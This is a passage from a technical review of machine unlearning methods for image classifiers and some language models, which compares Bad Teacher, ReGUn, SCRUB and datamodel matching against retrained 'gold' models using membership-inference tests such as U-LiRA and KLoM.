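The accuracy is surprisingly good for a student that is supposed to copy random guesses. One epoch at a low learning rate probably lowers the student's confidence greatly but often leaves the correct class on top. The attack detects the difference because it responds to more than the top class. Chundawat and colleagues count a lower attack probability as better, but matching the gold model would require 0.84 for babies, and the student's value is 0.58. With a vision transformer, the probability for sea images was 0.97 for the gold model and 0.12 for the student. Unusually low values make the forgotten images conspicuous,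 which is the Streisand effect that Chundawat and colleagues warn about.

Their *zero retrain forgetting* score has a similar problem. It equals 1 minus the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the unlearned model's predictions and the random teacher's on the forget set, so a score of 1 means the model is guessing. They write that the ideal score is the gold model's, and suggest estimating it from the original model's score on test images. But for rockets, they present a rise from 0.87 to 0.99 as effective forgetting, although the gold model scored only 0.93.

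In later tests, Bad Teacher also matched the gold model's accuracy better than its confidence. Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt, whose own method comes at the end of this section, removed 1% of the training images in the 200-class dataset Tiny-ImageNet from a Swin-T transformer. Bad Teacher classified 63.7% of the removed images correctly, compared with 61.5% for the gold model. Their membership attack ranks images by how likely they are to be training data. Its AUC, which is how often it ranks a forgotten image above an unseen one, was 50% for the gold model, as it should be. For Bad Teacher it was 25%, so an attacker who reversed the ranking would be right 75% of the time.

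Sun and colleagues measured activation distance from the gold model on ResNet-18 after removing 100 images from a CIFAR-10 class. Averaged over the ten classes, the distance was 0.72 for Bad Teacher and 0.58 for plain fine-tuning on the retain set. By this measure, Bad Teacher was further from the gold model than the fine-tuned network, which still classified every removed image correctly. *RULER* (2026) examines the internal representations of networks trained on tabular data. It found that a version of Bad Teacher passed tests of its outputs but, when 1% of the data was removed, pushed forgotten records further from the retained ones than four other approximate methods did.

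Using a better-informed teacher has given mixed results. Chundawat and colleagues tried one that had trained for a single epoch on half of the retain set. The divergence from the gold model's predictions fell from 0.04 to 0.02 for rockets but rose from 0.04 to 0.08 for mushrooms, and the speed-up over retraining dropped from about 70 times to about 20. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) trains its teacher on a selected support set until it reaches a chosen accuracy on that set. Raising that accuracy from 30% to 99% brought the teacher closer to the gold model on the forget set but hardly changed the final student. A moderately trained teacher therefore seems to be enough for that method. This matters because fully training a teacher on the whole retain set would produce the gold model itself, and unlearning would then save nothing over retraining.

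### A twin problem with a known gold model

A gold model classifies some removed images correctly and others incorrectly. Sun and colleagues call the first kind "easy" and the second "hard". In their method, Twin Machine Unlearning, they try to predict which images are hard, then lower accuracy on those only, using an existing technique such as random labels or the negative gradient.

To learn the difference, they need examples for which they know the gold model's answers, so they make up a second unlearning problem. They fine-tune the original model on some test images to produce a "twin" model, then imagine a request to remove those images. The original model was trained on everything except the test images, so it is the gold model for this request. A test image is easy if the original model classifies it correctly and hard otherwise.

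To keep the two problems alike, the ratio of test images to the rest of the data must match the ratio of the forget set to the retain set. If the forget set is 100 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, this means using about 100 test images.

A small neural network learns to separate easy images from hard ones using three features. The first is the image's distance from the most similar retained images of its class, measured in the network's second-to-last layer, since an image with similar images in the retain set is probably easy. The second is how much the prediction changes under a small adversarial change to the pixels, because hard images tend to lie near the boundary between classes. The third is the image's loss under a new network trained for only one or two epochs, since networks usually learn easy images first. After training on the twin problem, the classifier predicts which images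 in the real forget set are easy and which are hard.

Sun and colleagues removed 100 images from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes in turn and compared each unlearned model's accuracy on the removed images with the gold model's. The average gap was 4.2 percentage points for their twin method, 8 for Bad Teacher and 76.3 for the negative gradient. On ten classes of CIFAR-100, Bad Teacher's gap was 19.8 points, which was no improvement on the roughly 18 points that doing nothing would have left. They report a gap of 8.4 points for the twin method, but their figures for the ten classes average 9.6.

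The small gap in accuracy makes the classifier look better than it is. The classifier correctly labelled an average of 88.8% of the removed CIFAR-10 images as easy or hard, but labelling every image easy would have been right for 86.9%, the gold models' accuracy on those images. The accuracy gap must be small partly because errors cancel out, with some easy images labelled hard and some hard ones labelled easy. Such errors do not cancel in activation distance, which averaged 0.49 for the twin method. This is better than the 0.58 for plain fine-tuning, but by much less than the difference in accuracy suggests.

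The method also depends on the twin problem resembling the real one. Sun and colleagues assume that the test images and the forget set are independent samples from the same distribution. This holds in their experiments, where they chose the forget set at random within a class. A real deletion request might cover one person's photographs, all taken in the same room with the same camera, and the test set might contain nothing similar. Mislabelled images, such as the earlier cat labelled "chair", would cause a different problem, because a classifier trained on correctly labelled test images might classify a typical-looking cat as easy whatever its label.

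Even with random forget sets, the two problems differ in how the model learned the data. The original model trained on the forget set for 200 epochs, along with everything else, while the twin model saw the test images only in fine-tuning at the end. Features from the two models may therefore not mean quite the same thing. The predictions became less accurate as the forget set grew from 100 to 4,000 images, although they remained better than Bad Teacher's.

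### Held-out images as the reference

Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt (2026), in *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*, start from the same idea as LoTUS, that a model should treat forgotten images as it treats unseen ones. Their method, ReGUn, needs a set of held-out images that the original model never trained on. For each batch of forget images, it draws a batch of held-out images with the same number from each class. A frozen copy of the original model predicts the classes of the held-out images, and the average of its predictions, $q$, becomes the target for every image in the forget batch. The loss for a forget batch $B_f$ and a retain batch $B_r$ is

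$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\lambda_f}{|B_f|}\sum_{x\in B_f}\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x)\big) + \frac{\lambda_r}{|B_r|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B_r}\mathrm{CE}(x,y)$$

Each step needs only one more pass than ordinary fine-tuning on both sets. This pass goes through the frozen model, and the owner can compute that model's predictions in advance.

Mirlach and colleagues summarise closeness to retraining as the average difference from the gold model, in percentage points, over four measures: accuracy on the retain, forget and test sets, and the AUC of a membership attack. They removed a random 1%, 10% or 50% of the training images:

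| Network and dataset | Original (1% / 10% / 50%) | Bad Teacher | ReGUn |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 3.9 / 3.9 / 4.8 | 1.9 / 2.4 / 2.4 | 1.2 / 2.0 / 1.5 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 12.8 / 12.2 / 15.4 | 7.3 / 8.2 / 8.0 | 3.0 / 4.8 / 3.5 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 18.5 / 18.3 / 21.7 | 6.5 / 6.2 / 14.1 | 2.3 / 4.5 / 5.0 |
| Swin-T, Tiny-ImageNet | 19.2 / 19.6 / 23.6 | 6.8 / 7.0 / 6.7 | 5.8 / 3.1 / 1.4 |

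In nine of the twelve cases, ReGUn had the smallest gap of the ten methods tested. CIFAR-10 is not very informative here, because even the original model is within five points of the gold model.

On Swin-T, the gap shrinks as the forget set grows, although removing more data should be harder. This is partly because the gold model gets worse. From the smallest forget set to the largest, ReGUn's test accuracy was 52.3%, 52.7% and 45.6%, and the gold model's was 60.9%, 59.3% and 48.0%. With 1% of the data removed, ReGUn scored almost nine points below the gold model. Removing half the data lowers the gold model's accuracy too, so a similar loss in ReGUn adds less to the gap.

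The averaged target is also much cruder than the description "unseen behaviour" suggests. If a batch contains equal numbers of cats and dogs, and the original model recognises unseen cats and dogs well, $q$ is about 50% cat and 50% dog. The loss then pulls the prediction for every removed cat toward 50% cat, whereas the gold model might give it 80%. In a random batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images, all ten classes appear in similar numbers, so $q$ gives each about 10%, roughly what a random teacher would supply. ReGUn probably ends up near the gold model because the retain term keeps training it to recognise cats, and the two terms balance at a moderate confidence.

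The experiments with different teachers support this reading. Mirlach and colleagues replaced the original model with an actual retrained model as the teacher, which should have been ideal. At 10% forgetting, the gap on CIFAR-10 was 2.02 points with the retrained teacher and 1.99 with the original one, and on Swin-T it was 3.00 with either. They found that the two teachers disagree about individual held-out images, but that only 3% to 11% of this disagreement remains after averaging. Averaging therefore discards most of the extra information a gold model could provide, and they conclude that the original model is an adequate teacher for random forget sets.

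The number of held-out images hardly matters on CIFAR-10 either. At 1% forgetting, the gap was 1.73 points with 0.1% of the held-out images (four or five) and 1.86 with the full set of about 4,500. Swin-T needed more images. At 50% forgetting, its gap was 6.4 points with 0.1% of them (about nine) and 1.4 with 1% (about 90), and adding more did not help. A small sample is therefore enough, whether it is set aside before training or collected afterwards from the same source.

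The choice of teacher matters more when the owner removes an entire class, because the original model has learned that class and still gives it some probability, even after averaging. A retrained teacher does better. On CIFAR-10, ReGUn classified 3.4% of a removed class correctly, compared with 0% for the gold model. With 20 related classes removed from Swin-T, the attack's AUC was 61%, compared with 50% after retraining.

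ReGUn came closest overall to retraining when only half of a class was removed, but it gives every image in a batch the same target. A gold model would be confident about some of those images and wrong about others. Methods based on data attribution try to predict the gold model's output for each image separately.

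## Testing unlearned models against retrained ones, example by example

LoTUS, ReGUn and the rewinding step of SCRUB all target an average, so an unlearned model can meet their targets and still behave differently from the retrained model on most of the forgotten examples.

Suppose an owner removes four photographs, and researchers repeat both retraining and unlearning many times. The table shows how many of the resulting networks predict each photograph's training label. For the last column, an observer sees one prediction, equally likely to come from a retrained or an unlearned network, and makes the best possible guess about its source.

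| Photograph | Retrained | Unlearned | Observer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat in plain view | 98% | 60% | 69% |
| Cat behind a curtain | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Hairless cat | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Cat labelled "chair" | 2% | 60% | 79% |
| Average | 55% | 55% | 64.5% |

Unlearning went too far for the first two photographs and not far enough for the mislabelled one. These errors cancel out, so an attacker who applies a single rule to all four photographs, such as guessing "unlearned" whenever the prediction matches the label, is right exactly half the time. An attacker who uses a separate rule for each photograph does much better, because answering "chair" is evidence of an unlearned network, as is failing to recognise the cat in plain view.

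### U-LiRA

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, built an attack with a separate rule for each example. Their attack, U-LiRA, adapts LiRA, as Kurmanji and colleagues had done to test SCRUB. The attacker trains many imitations of the model under attack, called *shadow models*, some of which have unlearned the example while others never saw it. The attacker then converts the probability $p$ that each one gives the correct label into log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, and fits a Gaussian to each group. If the model under attack gives log-odds $o$, the probability that it has unlearned the example is

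$$\frac{\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_f,\sigma_f^2)}{\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_f,\sigma_f^2)+\mathcal{N}(o;\mu_u,\sigma_u^2)}$$

where $f$ marks the models that unlearned the example and $u$ those that never saw it. Suppose the two groups have mean log-odds of 3 and 1 (probabilities of 95% and 73%), each with a standard deviation of 1. A model that gives the correct label 92% has log-odds of about 2.5. The formula then gives 0.73, so the attacker guesses that the model has unlearned the example.

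Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. From each network they unlearned 40 different sets of 200 images, all from the same class, which gave 10,240 unlearned networks. They used half of these as shadow models and half as targets.

U-LiRA was compared with the most successful earlier attack, which applies one rule to every image. Before unlearning, both attacks were right more than 78% of the time. The two best unlearning methods, SCRUB and a form of fine-tuning that pushes many weights toward zero, brought the single-rule attack below 55%, but U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large. For example, if the single-rule attack is right 54% of the time, U-LiRA would be right 58% to 62% of the time. SCRUB therefore removes much of the leak, but less than earlier tests suggested. The methods ranked similarly under both attacks,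 so the easier single-rule attack may be good enough for choosing between them.

The results for individual images were less reassuring, because every method left some forgotten images easier to identify as training data than before. The same happened to more than half of the retained images under the two best methods, and to nearly 70% under the negative-gradient method, probably because further training on the retain set makes the network overfit to it. A deletion request can therefore reduce the privacy of people whose data stays in the training set.

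The test result for a single example also depends on chance. For one forgotten image, Hayes and colleagues produced 100 networks that differed only in the order of the training batches. U-LiRA identified the image as forgotten in 90 of them but not in the other ten.

They also tested PaLM 2, a Google language model. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary prompts and responses plus 300 invented ones (random strings, made-up private details and false answers) until it had memorised all 300. After ten epochs of unlearning, U-LiRA's accuracy was still about 80% or higher on the private details and false answers. On the random strings, its accuracy fell sharply after two epochs but returned to its starting level by the tenth. By then the model assigned the strings a far lower probability than a model that had never seen them, another case of the Streisand effect.

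Hayes and colleagues tried dropping each string from the unlearning process once its probability had fallen to the average for models that never saw it. U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time, because unlearning the remaining strings kept lowering the probability of those already dropped.

U-LiRA can miss leaks because it assumes the log-odds follow a Gaussian distribution. Hayes and colleagues constructed a case where the outputs for a forgotten example formed two clusters but had almost the same overall mean and spread as the outputs for an unseen one. U-LiRA's accuracy was about 58%, compared with nearly 80% for an attack that estimated the actual shape of the distributions.

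### The NeurIPS 2023 competition

Nearly 1,200 teams entered a 2023 unlearning competition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes the scoring, which combined the unlearned model's accuracy with a measure of forgetting based on $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-unlearning, a formal definition of unlearning. The measure estimated $\varepsilon$ separately for each forgotten example.

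An attack's success sets a lower limit on $\varepsilon$. If some rule flags a fraction $a$ of the unlearned models and a smaller fraction $b$ of the retrained ones, then $\varepsilon$ must be at least $\ln((a-\delta)/b)$. In the four-photograph example, 60% of unlearned networks and 2% of retrained ones classify the mislabelled cat as a chair, so with $\delta = 0$ the limit is $\ln 30 \approx 3.4$. The limit is 3.0 for the cat in plain view, 0.5 for the cat behind the curtain and zero for the hairless cat. A guarantee for the whole model has to cover the worst of the four, so its $\varepsilon$ must be at least 3.4, even though the unlearned and retrained networks have the same average accuracy on the four photographs.

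The best entries outperformed existing algorithms on this score, which Triantafillou and colleagues take as evidence of progress. When they varied the evaluation, the ranking of the leading methods stayed stable, so a version that needs less compute may be adequate. According to Hayes and colleagues, many of the top entries were variations on two simple methods. Both freeze the network's early layers. One fine-tunes the later layers on the retain set, while the other resets them and retrains them on the same data. In their basic form, these methods don't remove the forget set's influence on the frozen layers.

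### KLoM and the problem of ruined models

Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, compare unlearned models with retrained ones directly. Their measure is the *KL divergence of margins*, or KLoM. A margin is the amount by which a model's score for the correct label exceeds its scores for the others. For an input $x$,

$$\mathrm{KLoM}(x) = \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{safe}}(m_x)\,\|\,P_{\text{unlearned}}(m_x)\big)$$

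where $m_x$ is the margin on $x$. The "safe" models can be any useful models whose training did not involve the forget set, but Georgiev and colleagues normally use gold models.

Georgiev and colleagues train 100 gold models and another 100 models on all the data, then unlearn the forget set from each model in the second group. They sort each group's margins into a 20-bin histogram and compare the two histograms to get the KLoM score. They give empty bins a probability of 0.00001 to keep the logarithm finite, which caps the score at about 12. With 100 models per group the histograms are rough, and one gold model in a bin with no unlearned models adds about 0.07 to the score. Even two groups of gold models would therefore seldom score exactly zero. Georgiev and colleagues calculate KLoM for forgotten, retained and unseen inputs, and report the 95th percentile as well as the mean because the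 mean can hide a few badly handled examples.

A method that ruins the model can pass U-LiRA but not KLoM. Suppose that "unlearning" replaces every model with one whose margin is 7 on every input. The attacker sees that unlearned examples always have a margin of 7 and so guesses "forgotten" every time. This guess is right for every forgotten example and wrong for every unseen one, for an accuracy of 50%, which looks like perfect unlearning. The same happens with a model reduced to random guessing, since it treats forgotten and unseen examples alike. U-LiRA tests both kinds of example on models that have gone through unlearning, so it misses damage that affects both equally. KLoM detects the damage because it compares the ruined model's margins with the very different margins of working gold models.

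When the learning rate was too high, gradient ascent brought U-LiRA's accuracy close to 50% but also lowered validation accuracy by about 20%. A U-LiRA score is therefore informative only alongside the model's accuracy. Hayes and colleagues partly avoided this problem by discarding runs that failed the unlearning method's own success criteria.

Georgiev and colleagues tested gradient ascent, fine-tuning on the retain set and SCRUB on CIFAR-10 and on a 17-class subset of ImageNet. Measured by KLoM, these methods often produced models further from the gold models than the original model was. During a run of SCRUB, the model's outputs on many images reached the range of the gold models' outputs and then left it, but at different times for different images, so no single stopping point suits them all. To address this, Georgiev and colleagues propose datamodel matching, which predicts the gold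 model's output for each example in advance.

### Altered copies of the forgotten images

A model can match the gold model on a forgotten image and differ from it on slightly altered copies. In January 2026, Hsu and colleagues named this *residual knowledge* and measured it as a ratio:

$$r_\tau(x) = \frac{\Pr[\text{unlearned network labels } x' \text{ correctly}]}{\Pr[\text{retrained network labels } x' \text{ correctly}]}$$

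Here $x'$ is a copy of the forgotten image $x$ with random changes of size at most $\tau$, and the test uses 100 copies of each image. A ratio above 1 means the unlearned network recognises the copies more often than the retrained one does.

Hsu and colleagues tested eleven existing methods, three on a small subset of CIFAR-10 and eight on the full dataset. The ratio stayed above 1 for the kernel-based shift of 2020. Plain fine-tuning on the retain set left it about as high as in the original model. Gradient ascent pushed it below 1 even on unaltered images, a sign of too much forgetting. SCRUB's ratios were closer to those of their own method, which trains the network to misclassify altered copies.

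With changes of size 0.03, more than 7% of the forgotten images showed residual knowledge. That figure is hard to interpret alone because the ratio compares one unlearned network with one retrained network, and two retrained networks would also disagree on some altered copies. Hsu and colleagues prove that disagreement is unavoidable for high-dimensional inputs even under a typical $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ guarantee, but the proof assumes that the two models agree on at most half of all possible inputs, which need not hold for two accurate classifiers. Hsu and colleagues regard ratios below 1 as tolerable, and their own method produces them for larger changes. But for a deletion request, the gold model's ratio is 1, and an observer could detect a ratio below 1 as well as one above it.

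Their more conventional results are an independent check on the scrubbing methods. The table gives the difference from retraining, in percentage points, averaged over four measures: accuracy on the retain, forget and test sets, and the failure rate of a membership attack.

| Small subset | Gap | Full CIFAR-10 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.8 | Original model | 8.3 |
| One Newton step | 10.1 | Fine-tuning on the retain set | 8.2 |
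| Fisher forgetting | 9.5 | Gradient ascent | 21.3 |
| Kernel-based shift | 3.2 | SCRUB | 4.8 |

Fisher forgetting and the Newton step both left the network further from the retrained network than it was before unlearning. With Fisher forgetting, the noise lowered accuracy on the retain set by seven points, and the membership attack failed on 47% of the forgotten images, compared with 27% for the retrained network.

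### SCRUB's uneven record

On full CIFAR-10, SCRUB forgot too much by two measures and too little by a third. The unlearned network misclassified 12.5% of the forgotten images, slightly more than the retrained network's 9.5%, and its relearn time was more than 30 epochs, compared with 17. But the membership attack failed on only 7.1% of the forgotten images, compared with 22.5% after retraining.

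Tsiolakis, Perifanis and colleagues (2025) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks*. They tested SCRUB, negative gradient and SFTC on four image and tabular datasets, and found that SCRUB gave the most balanced protection, with little effect on the privacy of retained data. Negative gradient weakened the signs of membership in both the forget and retain sets. SFTC, which fine-tunes on the retain set while confusing the model about the forget set, made retained examples easier to identify, as Hayes and colleagues had found for several methods.

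These results are compatible with U-LiRA's. Tsiolakis and colleagues use unlearning to protect people whose data is especially exposed, so they treat any fall in the attack's success as an improvement. They also train a general attack classifier on the outputs of shadow models, and attacks of that type tend to overestimate privacy. The success of all three methods depended heavily on the learning rate and model size, so Tsiolakis and colleagues recommend measuring the attack's success after every epoch.

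### Two hundred deletion requests

Most of these experiments remove hundreds of images at once, but a real request may concern a single record. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) tested 200 such requests, one at a time, in *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning*. Their ridge regression model was trained on 35,476 crystal structures to predict formation energy. Ridge regression has an exact formula for the retrained model after each request, so the comparison involves no training randomness.

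For each request they divided the squared error on the deleted record after unlearning by the retrained model's squared error, so 1 is a perfect match. The medians were:

| Method | Error on deleted record | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| No update | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Damped Newton step | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| SCRUB-style update | 1.14 | 1.00 |
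| Gradient ascent | 3.08 | 1.08 |

The test errors are relative to the original model's. Gradient ascent had the largest gap from retraining, and even the SCRUB-style update was further from retraining than the original model was. Removing one record out of 35,476 hardly changes a stable model, so any method that does very little will look accurate. Polat and colleagues therefore argue that every comparison should include the original model as a control.

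An undamped Newton step would have matched retraining exactly, since the loss is quadratic. But the version tested adds 0.01 to the curvature, 10,000 times the ridge penalty, so it barely moves the weights along flat directions. All the methods ran at fixed, untuned settings, so the table is better evidence that a control is needed than of how well each method can perform at its best.

Polat and colleagues also found that, in 300 synthetic datasets, the median error on a deleted record after retraining was about eight times lower if one very similar record remained in the training data. Suppose that losses range from 0 to 1, the retrained model's expected loss on such a deleted record is 0.1, and the owner wants the unlearned model's expected loss on it to be 0.5. They prove that a method can achieve this and satisfy $(\varepsilon,0)$-unlearning only if $\varepsilon$ is at least $\ln 5 \approx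 1.6$.

However, a low error after retraining does not mean that the record had little influence. A larger model with a weaker penalty had a lower error after retraining for 132 of the 200 records, but its prediction changed more after deletion for 172 of the 200.

### Bounding the gap for each example

In November 2026, Xiao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds*, compared twelve unlearning methods on CIFAR-10 using *distribution non-overlap*. For each example, they estimate the distribution of the log-odds over many unlearned models, $P$, and over many models retrained from scratch, $Q$, and calculate

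$$1 - \int \min\big(P(s), Q(s)\big)\,ds$$

The non-overlap is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. It is averaged over examples in both the retain and forget roles. The best possible observer guesses right with probability 50% plus half the non-overlap, so a non-overlap of 0.90 corresponds to 95%.

One widely used method, SalUn, changes the weights it identifies as most important to the forget set. It scored 0.95 on a summary of average accuracies, where 1 means a perfect match with retraining, but its non-overlap was 0.90. An attack that ignored the unlearning step was right 51.9% of the time, compared with 92.4% for one that took the step into account. SCRUB's non-overlap was 0.36, and the same two attacks were right 52.2% and 68.7% of the time. A method labelled FF, the usual abbreviation for Fisher forgetting, had a non-overlap of 0.89 and took longer than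 retraining.

Xiao and colleagues propose SALA, an addition to existing unlearning methods. It first estimates the mean and spread of each example's log-odds with and without that example in the training data. During unlearning, it moves the log-odds of each forgotten example toward the "without" distribution and those of each retained example toward the "with" distribution. Unlearning stops once 95% of the examples are within two standard deviations of their targets. Each target also receives a random offset, so that repeated runs vary in much the same way as retrained models do. Adding SALA to SalUn lowered the non-overlap on CIFAR-10 from 0.90 to 0.14 and the stronger attack's success to 52.2%.

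They prove that under typical settings the non-overlap cannot exceed about 0.10, but the measured value was 0.14. Part of the excess may be estimation error, since even retrained models scored 0.06 in the same comparison. The theorem also requires each example to be close to its target in 95% of runs, whereas the stopping rule only ensures that 95% of the examples are close in one run. If the same 5% of examples miss every time, the rule is satisfied, but the theorem does not apply to those examples. SALA also trains on the same log-odds that the measure uses, so its score is weak evidence of what other outputs or the weights might reveal.

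### Cost, and evidence from larger models

All these tests require many trained networks:

| Test | Networks trained | Unlearning runs per method |
|---|---|---|
| U-LiRA, original experiment | 256 | 10,240 |
| U-LiRA, smaller version by Georgiev and colleagues | 50 | 2,000 |
| KLoM | 100 original, 100 retrained | 100 |
| Distribution non-overlap, CIFAR-10 | 64 | 64 |
| Residual knowledge | 3 original, 3 retrained | 3 |

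KLoM's 100 retrained networks serve only one forget set, whereas U-LiRA reuses its trained networks for thousands of random ones. But KLoM can test a related group of images, such as dogs that all face the same way, and such a group is closer to a real unlearning request than a random set is. Residual knowledge needs the fewest networks, but three of each are too few to show how much retrained networks normally vary.

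Because the test takes so much computation, most of the evidence comes from small image classifiers, which may leak more than larger systems do. The networks in the original U-LiRA experiment were trained for over 80 epochs on 25,000 images, without the random cropping and flipping that usually limit memorisation. They classified only 73% of test images correctly. A model trained on each example only once or twice would probably memorise less.

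The results on larger datasets are mixed. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, SalUn's non-overlap was 0.93, even worse than on CIFAR-10. Hsu and colleagues removed 650 of 130,000 images from a network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Their method differed from retraining by 5.3 points on average, compared with 6.3 for the original network. But the retrained network's test accuracy was four points below the original's, far more than losing 0.5% of the data would explain. Differences between training runs probably account for most of that gap, so the comparison is weak evidence about unlearning.

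For language models, the amount of memorisation seems to matter more than model size. When Xiao and colleagues unlearned Wikipedia passages from GPT-2, the stronger attack was right only 52% to 58% of the time for the existing methods. U-LiRA was right about 80% of the time or more on most of the examples that PaLM 2 had memorised. The PaLM 2 test was practical because every shadow model started from the same pretrained network and needed only a short fine-tuning run. Testing the removal of pretraining data this way would require repeating pretraining for every reference model.

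## Fine-tuning toward predicted outputs of the gold model

Georgiev and colleagues trace SCRUB's lack of a single good stopping point to what they call the *missing-targets problem*. A method that raises the loss on the forget set needs to stop when each example reaches the loss it would have had after retraining, but the model's owner does not know that value. They propose predicting the gold model's output for each example and then fine-tuning the original model to match the prediction.

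### Two photographs with different targets

Suppose the forget set contains two photographs, and the original model has a loss of 0.01 on both, so it gives each correct label a probability of 99%. A gold model would have a loss of 0.2 on the first (82%) and 2.5 on the second (8%), perhaps because the retain set has many photographs like the first and none like the second.

Gradient ascent raises the loss on both photographs. If the two losses rise at the same rate, the owner can stop at a loss of 0.2, which leaves the second photograph mostly remembered, or at 2.5, when the model gives the first photograph's label 8% instead of 82%. Stopping at 1.35 matches the gold model's average loss, but the model then gives both labels 26%, which is wrong for both photographs. Choosing a separate stopping point for each example would not fully solve this even if the owner knew the targets, as Hayes and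 colleagues found with PaLM 2.

The model's outputs on some forgotten examples should hardly change. In a blog post on their method, Georgiev and colleagues give the example of a Harry Potter sentence about a man who makes phone calls and shouts. A language model trained without the novel could still predict much of that sentence from other books. The gold model may also do worse than the original model on a retained photograph that closely resembles several forgotten ones, so a method that holds retain-set performance fixed has the wrong target there too.

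### Oracle matching

Georgiev and colleagues first asked what an owner could do with a gold model's outputs but not its weights. This is a thought experiment, since an owner with access to a gold model would not need to unlearn anything. In *oracle matching* ("oracle" is their word for the gold model), the owner fine-tunes the original model on the forget set and a small random sample of the retain set, minimising the squared difference between its logits and the gold model's. Logits are a network's scores for each class before they are converted to probabilities.

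Each example has its own target, and the gradient for that example shrinks to zero as the model's output reaches the target. Overshooting, which was common with SCRUB, became rare. Once the model's output on an example fell within the gold model's range, it generally stayed there, so the stopping time and learning rate mattered much less.

The tests of oracle matching used ResNet-9 networks on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 networks on Living-17, a 17-class subset of ImageNet. Oracle matching came close to the gold models with less than 5% of the computation of full retraining. Retraining from scratch needed more than 60% of its full running time to do as well on the forget set. A sample of retained images equal to 4% of the dataset, or 2,000 images for CIFAR-10, was enough to keep the model close to gold on most of the images not used in fine-tuning.

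Georgiev and colleagues conclude that, for the forget sets they studied, there is a network close to the original in weight space that behaves almost like a gold model. This closeness makes fine-tuning fast, but it also means the weights may keep much of what the original model learned.

### Why the forget examples have to be included

In the earlier two-weight example, the original model $(1,2)$ already gives the gold output on the retain example, so fine-tuning it to match that output alone changes nothing. The model moves to $(1,0)$ only when it is fine-tuned to match the gold output on the forget example.

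Georgiev and colleagues found the same pattern in ridge regression, where the gold model is unique and a method can be judged by its distance from the gold weights. They generated 100 training examples with 400 features each, fitted a model with a penalty of $\lambda = 4$, and removed five examples. They then compared four ways of reaching the gold weights by gradient descent:

| Method | Examples used | Result |
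|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with the penalty | Retain set | Converges slowly |
| Ordinary training plus gradient ascent | Both sets | Approaches gold, then diverges |
| Matching gold outputs | Retain set | Almost no progress |
| Oracle matching | Both sets | Converges fastest |

Less than 0.01% of the change needed to reach the gold weights lay in directions that affect outputs on the retain set. Gradient ascent moved the weights in the right direction at first, but without targets, nothing determined where it should stop.

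The convergence rates have exact formulas. Let $X$ be the matrix of all training inputs, $X_r$ the matrix of retained inputs, $\eta$ the learning rate and $w^*$ the gold weights. After $t$ steps from the original weights $w_D$,

$$w_t - w^* = \big(I - 2\eta X^T X\big)^t\,(w_D - w^*) \quad \text{for oracle matching,}$$

$$w_t - w^* = \big(I - 2\eta (X_r^T X_r + \lambda I)\big)^t\,(w_D - w^*) \quad \text{for ordinary training.}$$

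In directions that the retained inputs do not cover, $X_r^T X_r$ is zero, so in ordinary training only the penalty shrinks the error, multiplying it by $1 - 2\eta\lambda$ per step. Raising $\lambda$ to 400 made ordinary training slightly faster than oracle matching.

That advantage disappeared when the methods used small random batches. At the gold weights, every example's oracle-matching error is zero, so the gradient is zero on every batch and the model stays where it is. In ordinary training, the gradients from different examples cancel only when averaged over the whole retain set, so each small batch moves the weights away again. Georgiev and colleagues prove that, with a fixed learning rate, the expected squared error of oracle matching falls exponentially with the number of steps, while that of ordinary training falls no faster than $1/t^2$. The comparison assumes that the gold outputs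 are already available to oracle matching, so it explains why good targets help but not how to obtain them.

### Datamodels

A *datamodel* predicts a network's output on one particular input from the list of training examples used, without training the network. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, found that a linear formula is often enough. Each training example $i$ gets a weight $\beta_i(x)$ for the input $x$, and the predicted output after training on a subset $S'$ is

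$$\hat{f}_x(S') = \beta_0(x) + \sum_{i \in S'} \beta_i(x)$$

To fit the weights, they train many networks on random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the training data and record each network's output on $x$. They then solve a regression problem in which each trained network is one data point:

$$\min_{\beta}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(\hat{f}_x(S_j) - f_x(S_j)\big)^2 + \lambda\sum_i |\beta_i(x)|$$

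Here $f_x(S_j)$ is the observed output. The penalty pushes most weights to zero, since a prediction probably depends on only a small part of the training data. The same trained networks are used for every input, so only the regression has to be repeated for each one.

Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the CIFAR-10 training set, at 17 seconds each on one graphics processor. For new random halves, the predicted margins had a correlation above 0.99 with the average margins of networks trained on those halves.

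Datamodels are also useful when the removed examples are a small and often related group, as in unlearning, rather than a random half of the training set. Ilyas and colleagues used them to choose which training images to remove so that a particular prediction would change. For half of the CIFAR-10 test images, removing fewer than 200 chosen images (0.4% of the training set) made the network misclassify the test image.

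### Datamodel matching

Georgiev and colleagues estimate the gold model's output by starting from the original model's actual output and subtracting the weights of the forgotten examples:

$$h(x) = f_{w_D}(x) - \sum_{i \in D_f}\beta_i(x)$$

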